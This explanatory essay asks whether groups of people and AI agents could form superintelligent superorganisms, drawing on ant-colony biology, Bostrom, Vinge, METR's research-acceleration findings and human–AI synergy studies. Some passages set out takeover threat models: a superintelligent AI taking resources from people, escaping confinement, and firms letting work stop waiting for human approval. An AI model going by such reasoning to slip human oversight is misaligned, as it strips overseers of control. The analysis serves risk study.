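# Superintelligent collectives of humans and AI: how they could form and whether they are a distinct risk

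## What a superorganism of people and machines would be

A superorganism is a group of organisms so interdependent that it functions as one organism. The usual example is an ant colony. For several decades, writers in biology, computing and philosophy have suggested that people and their machines could form something similar, with abilities far beyond any person's. In a darker version of the idea, such a group causes a catastrophe that none of its members intends. Much of this is speculation.

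A firm of twenty people might use four thousand AI agents to find and repair flaws in other companies' software. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. If each agent finished one repair an hour, day and night, the firm would make 96,000 repairs a day. If all twenty people spent eight hours reading repairs, at five minutes each, they would get through 1,920, or 2 per cent. So the staff would read a sample and leave other agents to check the rest. They would spend most of the day choosing customers, setting budgets and answering complaints. Nobody at the firm could produce what it sells, and nobody could fully follow the work either, because the agents would divide it among themselves differently from hour to hour.

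The firm is invented, but its abilities are not far-fetched. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI runs that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that copy themselves when a task gets hard, hand pieces of it to the copies and recombine the results. It calls mixtures of people and AI "composite actors" and includes one person directing many agents among its examples. A human–AI composite, in this sense, is a group of people and AI systems whose joint behaviour one can study as that of a single system. This definition leaves open whether such a system is anything like an organism,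 a question biologists have debated about ant colonies for more than a century.

### The ant colony

In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, a 1910 lecture published in 1911, William Morton Wheeler, an American zoologist who had spent years watching ants, argued that a colony is a true organism, not just similar to one. He defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities that feeds itself, reproduces, and protects itself and usually its offspring from disturbance. A colony does all of this as a whole. It also keeps its identity and generally resists fusion with other colonies. The queen and the virgin males and females correspond to an animal's germ cells, and the sterile workers and soldiers correspond to the rest of its body. A colony can also repair itself. If an experimenter removes the workers from a young colony, a queen with enough fat in reserve will rear another brood of them.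 If the queen goes missing, one of the workers will often begin to lay eggs, though this repair is incomplete because the eggs are unfertilised.

Wheeler quoted Solomon's remark that ants have "neither guide, overseer nor ruler", and had little patience with contemporaries who put a mystical "spirit of the hive" in the ruler's place. This is probably the most useful point in the lecture for understanding firms, because it shows that a group can coordinate without anyone in command. However, the absence of a ruler does not settle how much control there is. In *Revising the Superorganism*, Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno (2019) dispute the mainstream view that local interactions between insects explain everything a complex colony does. In their case study of the honey bee, they find a higher level of regulation acting on those interactions.

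Wheeler also described colonies composed of two species. Amazon ants cannot dig a nest or tend their own young, and they can eat only from the mouths of workers that they have kidnapped, as larvae and pupae, from other ants' nests. The amazons reproduce and fight, the kidnapped workers do the labour, and the colony stays mixed for as long as it lasts. So a colony can have two kinds of member with very different stakes in its future. The same is true of a company of people and software, although the parallel is loose and does not show which of them is in the amazons' position.

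The word "superorganism" came into Wheeler's work later. According to Canciani and colleagues, the concept declined steeply after the 1960s, when biologists began to prefer explanations based on genes and kinship. It returned after David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober tied it to natural selection by counting a colony as a superorganism if selection between colonies outweighs selection within them. Some biologists use a stricter definition. *Superorganismal anisogamy*, a study of queens and males in social insects, requires reproductive and non-reproductive castes that have irreversibly different bodies and cannot do without each other. The firm falls far short of that standard, because its staff can have children, resign and work for someone else.

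Francis Heylighen, a Belgian systems theorist and one of the idea's strongest supporters, concedes much of this in *The Global Superorganism* (2007). He writes that human society is probably more like a sponge or a slime mould, whose cells can survive alone as well as together. But he argues that it can be useful to model society as an organism, whether or not it strictly is one. That seems the right way to use the word "superorganism" when the members include software.

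### Faster, more numerous or better

The firm and the more ambitious visions have ability in common. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that superhuman ability could take. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, just as people do work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence is a system of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system across many very general domains. Adding more minds or organising them better improves it.

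The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, points out that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Collectives need work that splits into parts, and communication between the parts adds overhead. The guide also suggests that a speed superintelligence could do anything a comparable collective one could. A group gains from the variety of its members, but one fast mind could try various approaches in turn. If that is right, the collective form is the weakest of the three. However, people already know how to build it by hiring more people or running more copies of an AI, whereas nobody can run a human brain at ten times its speed.

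Quality is harder to achieve by adding members. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, acknowledges that corporations come closest to the collective form, but expresses doubt that ten thousand average physicists working together would have invented general relativity. The firm in the example has many members, and its agents give it considerable speed, but nothing in its description shows that it has quality. However, one of Bostrom's forms can lead to another. A collective that was good at AI research might build a system capable of thoughts its builders could not have. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents as one of four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside bigger models, new kinds of AI and self-improving systems. They expect that several could proceed at the same time.

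Much of the disagreement over whether superintelligent collectives already exist is about how capable a collective must be to count as one. The economist Glen Weyl, in remarks that appear in Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), holds that superintelligence is already everywhere, in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. By that standard the twenty-person firm qualifies, and so does a railway. Bostrom compares a candidate with the best present-day systems, including organisations, and Genewein and colleagues likewise describe superintelligence as more capable than large human organisations. By their standard the firm fails, because it does only one thing extremely well and a collective superintelligence would have to excel at nearly everything.

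### Networks that wake up

The idea of a superorganism that includes machines is older than current AI. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent on their own. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users. Interfaces might become so intimate that users would count as superhuman. Biologists might improve the natural brain. The network route is the origin of the idea discussed here, because it makes people part of the new entity from the start.

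Vinge thought that building up from people was very likely easier than creating pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. In his paper, he notes that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. His proposed projects include teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, and software for group work whose designers would regard the group as a "combination organism" that needs its own rules of order. He had hoped that this approach would also be safer, but he ends up unsure, and warns that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He also asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, a question that anticipates Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality.

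In the same year, the biologist Gregory Stock went much further in *Metaman*, arguing that human society and its technology already form one immense being that is literally alive. The roboticist Hans Moravec reviewed the book enthusiastically in *Mankind Unified, Transcended* and summarized its description of this being. Roads, railways, pipes and cables carry its materials and energy. Its memory is stored in minds, libraries and data banks, and most of its decisions emerge from markets and politics rather than being made in any one place.

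Moravec made two criticisms of Stock's account that still hold up. Neither assumes that the superorganism wants anything. First, Stock emphasized how robust the superorganism was but left out the drawback of making everything depend on one system. Depressions, speculative bubbles and nationwide blackouts hint at how a system that no one fully understands could break down. Second, Stock expected people to remain part of the superorganism more or less indefinitely, but Moravec thought they would not stay competitive as components for long.

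The global brain is a related but milder idea. H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent world encyclopaedia, in the 1930s, and Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982. Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, uses it for the network that people form with their computers, knowledge bases and communication links. In his account, nobody controls this network, and its intelligence lies in the interactions. Russell and others had argued that a new level of organisation would emerge once the number of people approached the number of neurons in a brain and the links between people grew fast enough. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy that leaves open precisely how and why anything would emerge. The same objection applies to much later writing, including some about AI.

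The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, tries to turn this picture into an argument. Its premises are that AI systems become "hyperintelligent", that at least one such system acquires an integrated presence across the internet and behaves as a complex adaptive system, and that people become nodes in it by exchanging information with it, whether through a phone or a brain implant. She concludes that people connected in this way are part of a global brain. The first premise is easy to accept, because Schneider counts as hyperintelligent any system with the profile of a savant, far better than people at some things and much worse at others, and current chatbots already fit. The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about integration. Schneider says it is hard to tell whether that premise is true yet, but she expects it to become true within five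 to ten years if present trends continue.

The idea has no settled name, and "composite superintelligent superorganism" is not an established technical term. The nearest wording is probably in *Systems of Global Governance in the Era of Human-Machine Convergence* (2018), which forecasts a "super-organism" of humans and connected "things". The word also has a different meaning in the literature on AI risk. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman used it for groups made up of software copies of human brains, with no living people, whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

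### Capable, purposeful, evolving

Much of the confusion about superorganisms comes from conflating three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that the group is highly capable. A stronger claim is that the group has goals of its own, which need not be the goals of any member. The strongest is that it reproduces and evolves as a unit, so that selection acts on whole groups and shapes them to persist. Schneider defines global brains as systems that process information, "evolve goals and exhibit agential behaviors", so the definition includes both capability and purpose. Stock infers from the scale of what civilisation does that it is alive. The steps from capability to purpose and from scale to life may be right, but each needs an argument.

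A collective can be capable without having a purpose of its own. By 2010, volunteers had written more than three million English Wikipedia articles, which none of them could have done alone. Heylighen considers Wikipedia close to Wells's world memory but still far from an active, autonomous brain. The firm could also lack a purpose of its own. If its 96,000 repairs a day result from every agent following its instructions and every employee doing a job, they can be fully explained without an aim belonging to the firm as a whole. There would be more reason to attribute such an aim to the firm if it kept steering towards the same result while its staff and agents came and went, and if it found ways round obstacles, including its own staff's objections. Philosophers of group agency have worked out conditions for saying that a group itself has judgments and desires.

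A group can also have purposes without evolving. Evans and colleagues observe that a corporation or a state acts with a collective agency that no member can fully control. If they are right, and a firm does pursue market share as a goal of its own, it could do so for thirty years and then close without leaving descendants. Heylighen accepts that societies generally do not reproduce but denies that this stops them from being alive, since a person without children is alive too. His best candidates for offspring are Britain's former colonies, which he compares to the offshoots of a vine.

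Evolution would require copies of the firm that inherited its peculiarities and flourished or failed because of them. Someone could copy the agents and their instructions in an afternoon, but not the twenty people. Biologists use the term "transition in individuality" for a change in which separate units become parts of a new unit that reproduces and is selected as a whole. *Human societal development*, a 2023 paper, recounts that some scientists have proposed since the mid-1990s that humanity is going through such a transition. But a 1995 paper listed in the annotated bibliography *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* concluded that humanity could not yet count as a superorganism and faced serious obstacles to becoming one.

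The claims get harder to establish, but the harder ones don't imply the easier ones. An ant colony, for example, reproduces and undergoes selection but is not superintelligent. A group also isn't necessarily more dangerous because a harder claim is true of it. A group with no goals may still do enormous damage if it acts faster and on a larger scale than any of its members can follow, as happens in a financial bubble.

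### The comparison case

Much of the best-known writing on catastrophic risk from AI is instead about a single AI system whose own goals conflict with human interests. Such a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues or produces outcomes that the people affected do not want. Schneider calls the usual story the Standard View. In it, engineers build an AI with the general abilities of a person, the AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is superintelligent, and humanity may get only one chance to make sure that its values are acceptable. Vinge quotes an earlier version of the core idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

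Bostrom made the best-known argument for expecting superintelligent AI to be dangerous. High intelligence does not determine a system's goals, so a very capable AI could have almost any final goal. Almost any final goal would give it a reason to gather resources, and a superintelligent system would be able to take them, from people if necessary. Confining the system may not prevent this. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and concludes that the prisoner would find a way out.

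In this picture, the goal is inside the AI, and people are outside it as its makers, guards or victims. The firm includes people, who approve budgets, pass on instructions and draw salaries. If the firm as a whole has a direction, nobody can find it by examining one of the four thousand agents.

Evans and colleagues think that the picture of a single ascending mind is "almost certainly wrong", because earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new forms of social organisation. These precedents make the collective route more plausible but don't rule out a single mind, and Genewein and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Schneider worries about a case between the two, the AI Megasystem Control Problem, in which separate commercial AI services organise themselves into an opaque system that ordinary alignment techniques, designed for one model at a time, would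 miss.

The two kinds of danger can also occur together, since one of the firm's agents might itself be misaligned and do harm from within. To isolate the danger specific to the composite, we have to assume that every agent would pass inspection alone and that all twenty people are honest and careful, and then ask what could still go wrong.

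## How a group becomes more capable than its members

A group of honest people and well-behaved agents could do great harm only if the group were very capable, so it helps to know where a group's ability comes from. Most of it comes from ordinary mechanisms that also work in a hospital or a pub quiz team. Some of these mechanisms work far better with software than with people, and at least one may work worse.

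### Guesses, skills and hours

The simplest mechanism is averaging, which doesn't require the members to meet. Suppose a hundred people guess the weight of a crate, and each is typically wrong by 10 kilograms, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, most cancel out. The typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so here it falls to 1 kilogram. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey of evidence about groups, describes a 1924 experiment by Gordon in which people estimated an object's weight. The averages were more accurate than the individual estimates, and larger groups were more accurate than smaller ones.

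Averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. If each person's error has a standard deviation of σ, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n guesses has a standard deviation of σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). As the group grows, this falls towards σ√ρ but never below it. With a correlation of just 0.25, the hundred people's average would still be off by about 5 kilograms, and the average of a million people would be hardly any better.

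A group can also collect suggestions and keep the best one. If the quality of suggestions averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best of ten would average about 131, the best of a hundred about 150 and the best of a thousand about 165. Each step takes ten times as many people and adds less than the one before. The group also has to recognise the best suggestion, which can be as hard as thinking of it. But people seem to be good at rejecting one another's bad ideas. In a 1932 experiment by Shaw, also in the AI Impacts survey, groups of four solved reasoning and word problems much more often than individuals did. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the proposer usually rejected them.

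Division of labour lets a group do more kinds of work. A hospital treats more kinds of illness than any of its doctors could, although a patient who needs a heart operation still depends on a particular surgeon. Parallel work lets a group do more of the same work, since ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. Neither helps much when the parts of a job depend closely on each other. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them, perhaps because every word has to fit the others. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that groups beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

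### Measuring a group's intelligence

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, measured for the group as a whole. Individuals who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern in a single statistical factor, general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups, which they called c, by studying 699 people working in groups of two to five.

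In the first of two studies, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations, and then played checkers against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, although the average correlation was a modest 0.28. One factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores and the next for only 18 per cent, much as in individual intelligence tests. A group's score on the first factor, called c, correlated at 0.52 with its result at checkers. The average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.18 with that result, too low to rule out chance with so few groups.

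The second study, of 152 groups, gave nearly the same split, 44 and 20 per cent. It ended with an architectural design problem, which the researchers also gave to 63 people working alone. Intelligence predicted how well those people did, but a group's average intelligence did not predict its performance. Across both studies, c was higher in groups whose members were good at judging emotions from pictures of people's eyes, and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

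Critics questioned the factor and its apparent independence from individual intelligence. Credé and Howardson argued in 2017 that the evidence for a single factor was weak, and that groups making little effort could have produced some of the correlations. In the same year, Bates and Gupta reported three studies with 312 people in which individual IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from taking turns. In 2021, Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, and reported a robust general factor that depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. Woolley co-wrote that paper, so it wasn't an independent check. The way a group works together probably affects its results, but researchers still dispute how much it matters compared with talent.

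A general factor describes differences between groups, so even a well-established one would not show that groups outperform their members. It could appear even if every group did worse than its best member would have done alone.

### Aircraft and Go

Companies are a better test because they have had centuries and a great deal of money to get good at combining people's abilities. In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warnings about superintelligence, argues that Boeing can very likely design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But he thinks a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. A group did play a top player at chess in 1999, when Garry Kasparov beat the rest of the world in an internet game in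 which his opponents chose their moves by public vote.

The difference is in how the steps of the work depend on each other. One engineer can design a wing while another designs the landing gear, if they agree on where the two meet. But a Go player has to work out the likely reply to a move before thinking about the move after that. A thousand people could each examine a different line of play, but they could not easily pass on their sense of which lines matter. They also could not think through any single line faster than one person can, a limit the Arbital entry describes as "speed does not parallelize".

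Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing aircraft, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it would explain why outsiders can often see a better plan than the company's own.

The Go example is out of date, because a company that had to play today would use a program that beats every human champion. The company would become superhuman at Go by adding a member that already was, without getting better at pooling its staff's abilities. Many of the gains in a human–AI composite could be of this kind. Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together are needed to distinguish these gains from those that come from the combination.

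### Waiting for one person

Computer designers have a formula for how much faster a job gets when only part of it divides. It takes its name from Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967. If a share p of the job can be split among n workers, and the rest has to proceed at its old pace, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

Suppose a job would take 100 hours, 10 of them spent waiting for one person's decisions. A thousand agents can split the other 90 hours of work and finish it in about five minutes. The whole job then takes 10.09 hours, which is only about 9.9 times faster. If only one of the 100 hours is spent waiting, the job becomes about 91 times faster.

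| Share of the work that waits for a person | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | 4,000 agents | Limit with any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 | 98 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |

A manager in the first row who already has a thousand agents gains almost nothing by adding three thousand more, while moving down a row makes the work about nine times faster. So once agents are cheap, the best way to speed up a group is to stop making work wait for people, and even a manager who has no objection to human oversight can reach that conclusion. If the staff of the twenty-person firm insisted on reading every repair, a competitor of the same size whose staff read only a sample could deliver fifty times as many. Everyone at that competitor might keep their job, but they could no longer stop work by withholding approval, because it would no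 longer wait for them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this pressure within the company. By May 2026 its AI model, Claude, was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's products and systems. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. An automated Claude reviewer already reads proposed changes before they take effect, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Automated review is easy to defend because it improves safety as well as speed.

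Real bottlenecks often limit output less than the formula assumes. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, applied a similar calculation to Anthropic's researchers. If coding used to take half their time, and their other work strictly limited how much code they could use, then even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise. Either the other work limits coding less strictly than that, or much of the new code is padding. Kwa allows for some of both and estimates that coding agents alone made researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree. Where the rules require a signature, however, the work has to wait for it.

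### When the members are software

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists three advantages that groups of AI agents have over groups of people. The agents can be copies of a single model, whereas a company can hire more engineers but cannot copy its best one. They can exchange information at very high bandwidth. One coordinating agent can also, in principle, deal with all the others directly. If a human manager can handle ten people, an instruction has to be passed on four times to get from the top of a company to 4,000 workers, and somebody can misunderstand it each time.

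Agents can also be fast individually, so Yudkowsky's point about speed applies only where the work has to wait for people. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken two to three days. Because the work was serial, extra staff would not have sped it up much.

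In another of Anthropic's examples, a group of agents worked in parallel on an open research problem, how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents, which shared their findings, closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of having many agents from the ability of each one.

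Tomašev and colleagues count copying as an advantage partly because copies are less likely to work against each other. But copies of one model have had the same training, so they are likely to share many of their mistakes, and averaging their answers doesn't remove shared mistakes. On a question that the model tends to get wrong, a thousand copies may be little better than one. A group therefore has to trade off agreement among its members against their ability to catch each other's errors.

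### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a single AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that it might first appear as a patchwork, a network of agents that has general intelligence although no single agent does. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A sends agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and A combines the results.

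The argument that such networks will grow is largely economic. The most powerful model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will prefer cheap specialists and will need ways to route work among them. Shared technical standards already let agents find and call on each other. General ability could build up slowly as more skills join the network, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces better software for distributing tasks. It might not need a central coordinator, because agents could buy skills from each other, so people might not notice when it emerged.

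Part of this argument has weakened since 2025. The paper assumes that single agents have large gaps, and says that most models could complete only software tasks shorter than three hours. Within months, METR found that one of Anthropic's models could complete tasks of at least 16 hours. As single models become more general, there are fewer gaps for a network to fill. But the arguments from cost and parallel work apply just as well to a network whose members are all highly capable.

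The paper also considers a mixed network, in which people supply abilities that the agents lack. It raises the objection that general intelligence is easy to achieve if a person is allowed to help, and answers that it depends on what the people do. A network would still count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if it gave people only narrow, specialised or physical tasks "while remaining solely responsible for setting the objectives". The twenty-person firm does not meet that description, since its staff still choose the customers and set the budgets. It would come much closer if the agents took over those choices and hired people to visit server rooms.

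Elsewhere the paper predicts that people in an economy of agents will mainly be orchestrators and verifiers, which is nearly the reverse. Both descriptions could fit the same network at different times. Other work has to wait for orchestration and verification, so Amdahl's law implies that a business has the most reason to automate those jobs.

### A company that improves its own thinking

Yudkowsky's comparison includes another limit on companies, which may matter more than speed. A company relies on its employees' brains and cannot redesign them, whereas a self-improving AI could redesign itself. When a company tries to become smarter in other ways, it tends to get bogged down in bureaucracy.

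AI developers now do part of their thinking with software they build themselves. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much this was speeding up research at Anthropic, and concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index of benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain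 the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot verify some of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

If progress has doubled, the researchers' own labour may have become far more than twice as effective. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that because progress depends on training compute as well as better methods, methods must be improving two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour must have become roughly four to nine times as effective, and by now perhaps ten times, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the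 assessment, compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that hiring any number of people could have had the same effect, which fits Yudkowsky's point that more people do not make thought faster.

The figure of ten depends on several rough assumptions. Anthropic staff informally report a similar gain, about twelvefold, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

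Yudkowsky's claim no longer holds for a company like Anthropic, even at the low end of METR's range, because the company improves some of the algorithms it thinks with and uses the results in its next round of research. But this is still a group of people and software improving one of its parts. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, and people at Anthropic still choose the goals. If an ordinary business like the twenty-person firm rents its models, it can rewrite its agents' instructions, but its basic thinking improves only when its supplier releases something new.

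Under Amdahl's law, the remaining human work should eventually slow this process. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but also that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Who found the enzymes?

As people and AI systems work more closely together, it gets harder to tell which of them was responsible for a result. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The new enzymes came from viruses that infect bacteria, and their function was still unknown. According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* (2026), about 950 agents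 analysed more than 200,000 sequences before researchers tested the finding in the laboratory.

Within days a biologist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, disputed the credit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) recounts that Mestre's team in Copenhagen had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished work with Claude while using it for research. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. Hunt's October CNN story, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), reported that Mestre considered the result essentially the same as the team's own. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested.

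Settling the disputed facts about who influenced whom would not settle who deserves credit for the discovery. A natural test is to ask whether it would have happened without a given contributor. The human scientists did all the laboratory work, so there would have been no confirmed finding without them, and by this test they deserve all the credit. The agents deserve all of it too, because without them there would probably have been no search of that size. Yet removing any one of the 950 agents would have made almost no difference, so each of them deserves practically none. These shares of credit don't add up to a whole. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem with blame in large networks of agents, and call it by an old name, the "problem of many hands".

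## Whether people and AI together outperform either alone

To see what people and AI each contribute, researchers can use tasks smaller than the search for those enzymes, which nobody can repeat without the scientists or without the agents. They give the same scans, essays or forecasts to people alone, to an AI alone and to people who can use the AI, and compare the scores. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone, and synergy means that they also do better than the AI alone.

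People with AI can fairly easily outperform people alone, which is called augmentation, as the company did when it let a program play Go for it. But if people add nothing to what AI can already do, a mixed group is superintelligent only because its AI is.

### The average of 420 papers

The broadest summary of these experiments is probably an automated one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. They converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the amount that individual scores typically vary:

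g = (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation.

g also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If people average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 65, g is 0.5.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70 per cent of people without it. But only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, they would score 3.5 points lower.

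The same three researchers had found this pattern in 2024, when they pooled 370 comparisons from 74 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. They estimated 0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The newer interval for synergy includes the older figure, so the difference isn't good evidence that teams have got worse. However, the two collections of studies hardly overlap, and having chatbots that can discuss a problem and revise their answers does not seem to have fixed the negative synergy.

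Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This makes sense because somebody has to choose between two answers when both work on the same question, and there is less to disagree about when one writes the code and the other interviews the customer. But the evidence is weak. The difference in synergy had a p-value of 0.031, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so they treat this result as a hypothesis for future experiments.

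About 94 per cent of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the overall average of −0.35 is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. That average is based on 54 experiments, and removing eight unusual ones changes it to −0.20. Using the better of two measured scores as the benchmark also biases the comparison slightly against the team, because the higher score will tend to have benefited from luck. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so many of the AI systems in it must be well behind the best of late 2026.

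Some of the best evidence against human–AI synergy comes from an analysis by a human–AI team with a very clear division of labour. AI agents did most of the work, searching for papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. The three researchers wrote the rules and checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

### When to overrule the machine

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out exactly when a second opinion makes the final answer worse. They consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a particular disease. A person and an AI each answer it, and then someone, usually the same person, gives a final answer.

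Suppose that the final answer follows both of them wherever they agree. Then only the disagreements can make the team better or worse than its members, and the accounting is simple:

team's score − AI's score = correct human overrides − wrong human overrides

team's score − person's score = correct AI corrections − harmful AI corrections.

In a correct override, the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final answer followed the person. In a harmful correction, the person was also right and the AI wrong, but the final answer followed the AI. The team achieves synergy if it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

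For example, a doctor and an AI might each judge the same 100 scans.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 19 |
| Only the doctor | 5 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 83 |

Alone, the AI would get 85 cases right and the doctor 65. When they work together, the doctor corrects the AI in four of the five cases where only the doctor is right, but wrongly overrides it in six of the 25 where only the AI is right. The team therefore gets 83 right, two fewer than the AI alone. It still beats the doctor alone by 18, because the AI corrects 19 of the doctor's errors and introduces one. This is augmentation without synergy, which is also the average result across the 420 papers.

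The doctor in this example is fairly careful, holding firm in 80 per cent of the cases where they should and giving way in 76 per cent of the cases where they should. But when the two disagree, the AI is right five times out of six, so overriding it is likely to be a mistake unless something about the particular case gives the doctor a reason to. Knowing how accurate each of them is overall is not enough for the pair to outperform the AI, because always following the more accurate member can only match that member's accuracy.

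Improving the AI can also make an equally skilled doctor much less likely to help. Suppose a new version gets three of the doctor's five special cases right and is otherwise unchanged. The AI now scores 88, and the doctor has only two cases left to correct. Even a doctor who catches both can make only one wrong override in 25 without doing more harm than good.

Campagner and colleagues applied this accounting to seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Only three showed synergy. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and wrong overrides outnumbered correct ones. When radiologists read knee scans, for example, they were right 76 per cent of the time alone, compared with 80 per cent for the AI and 77 per cent for the final decisions. The radiologists overrode the AI correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times.

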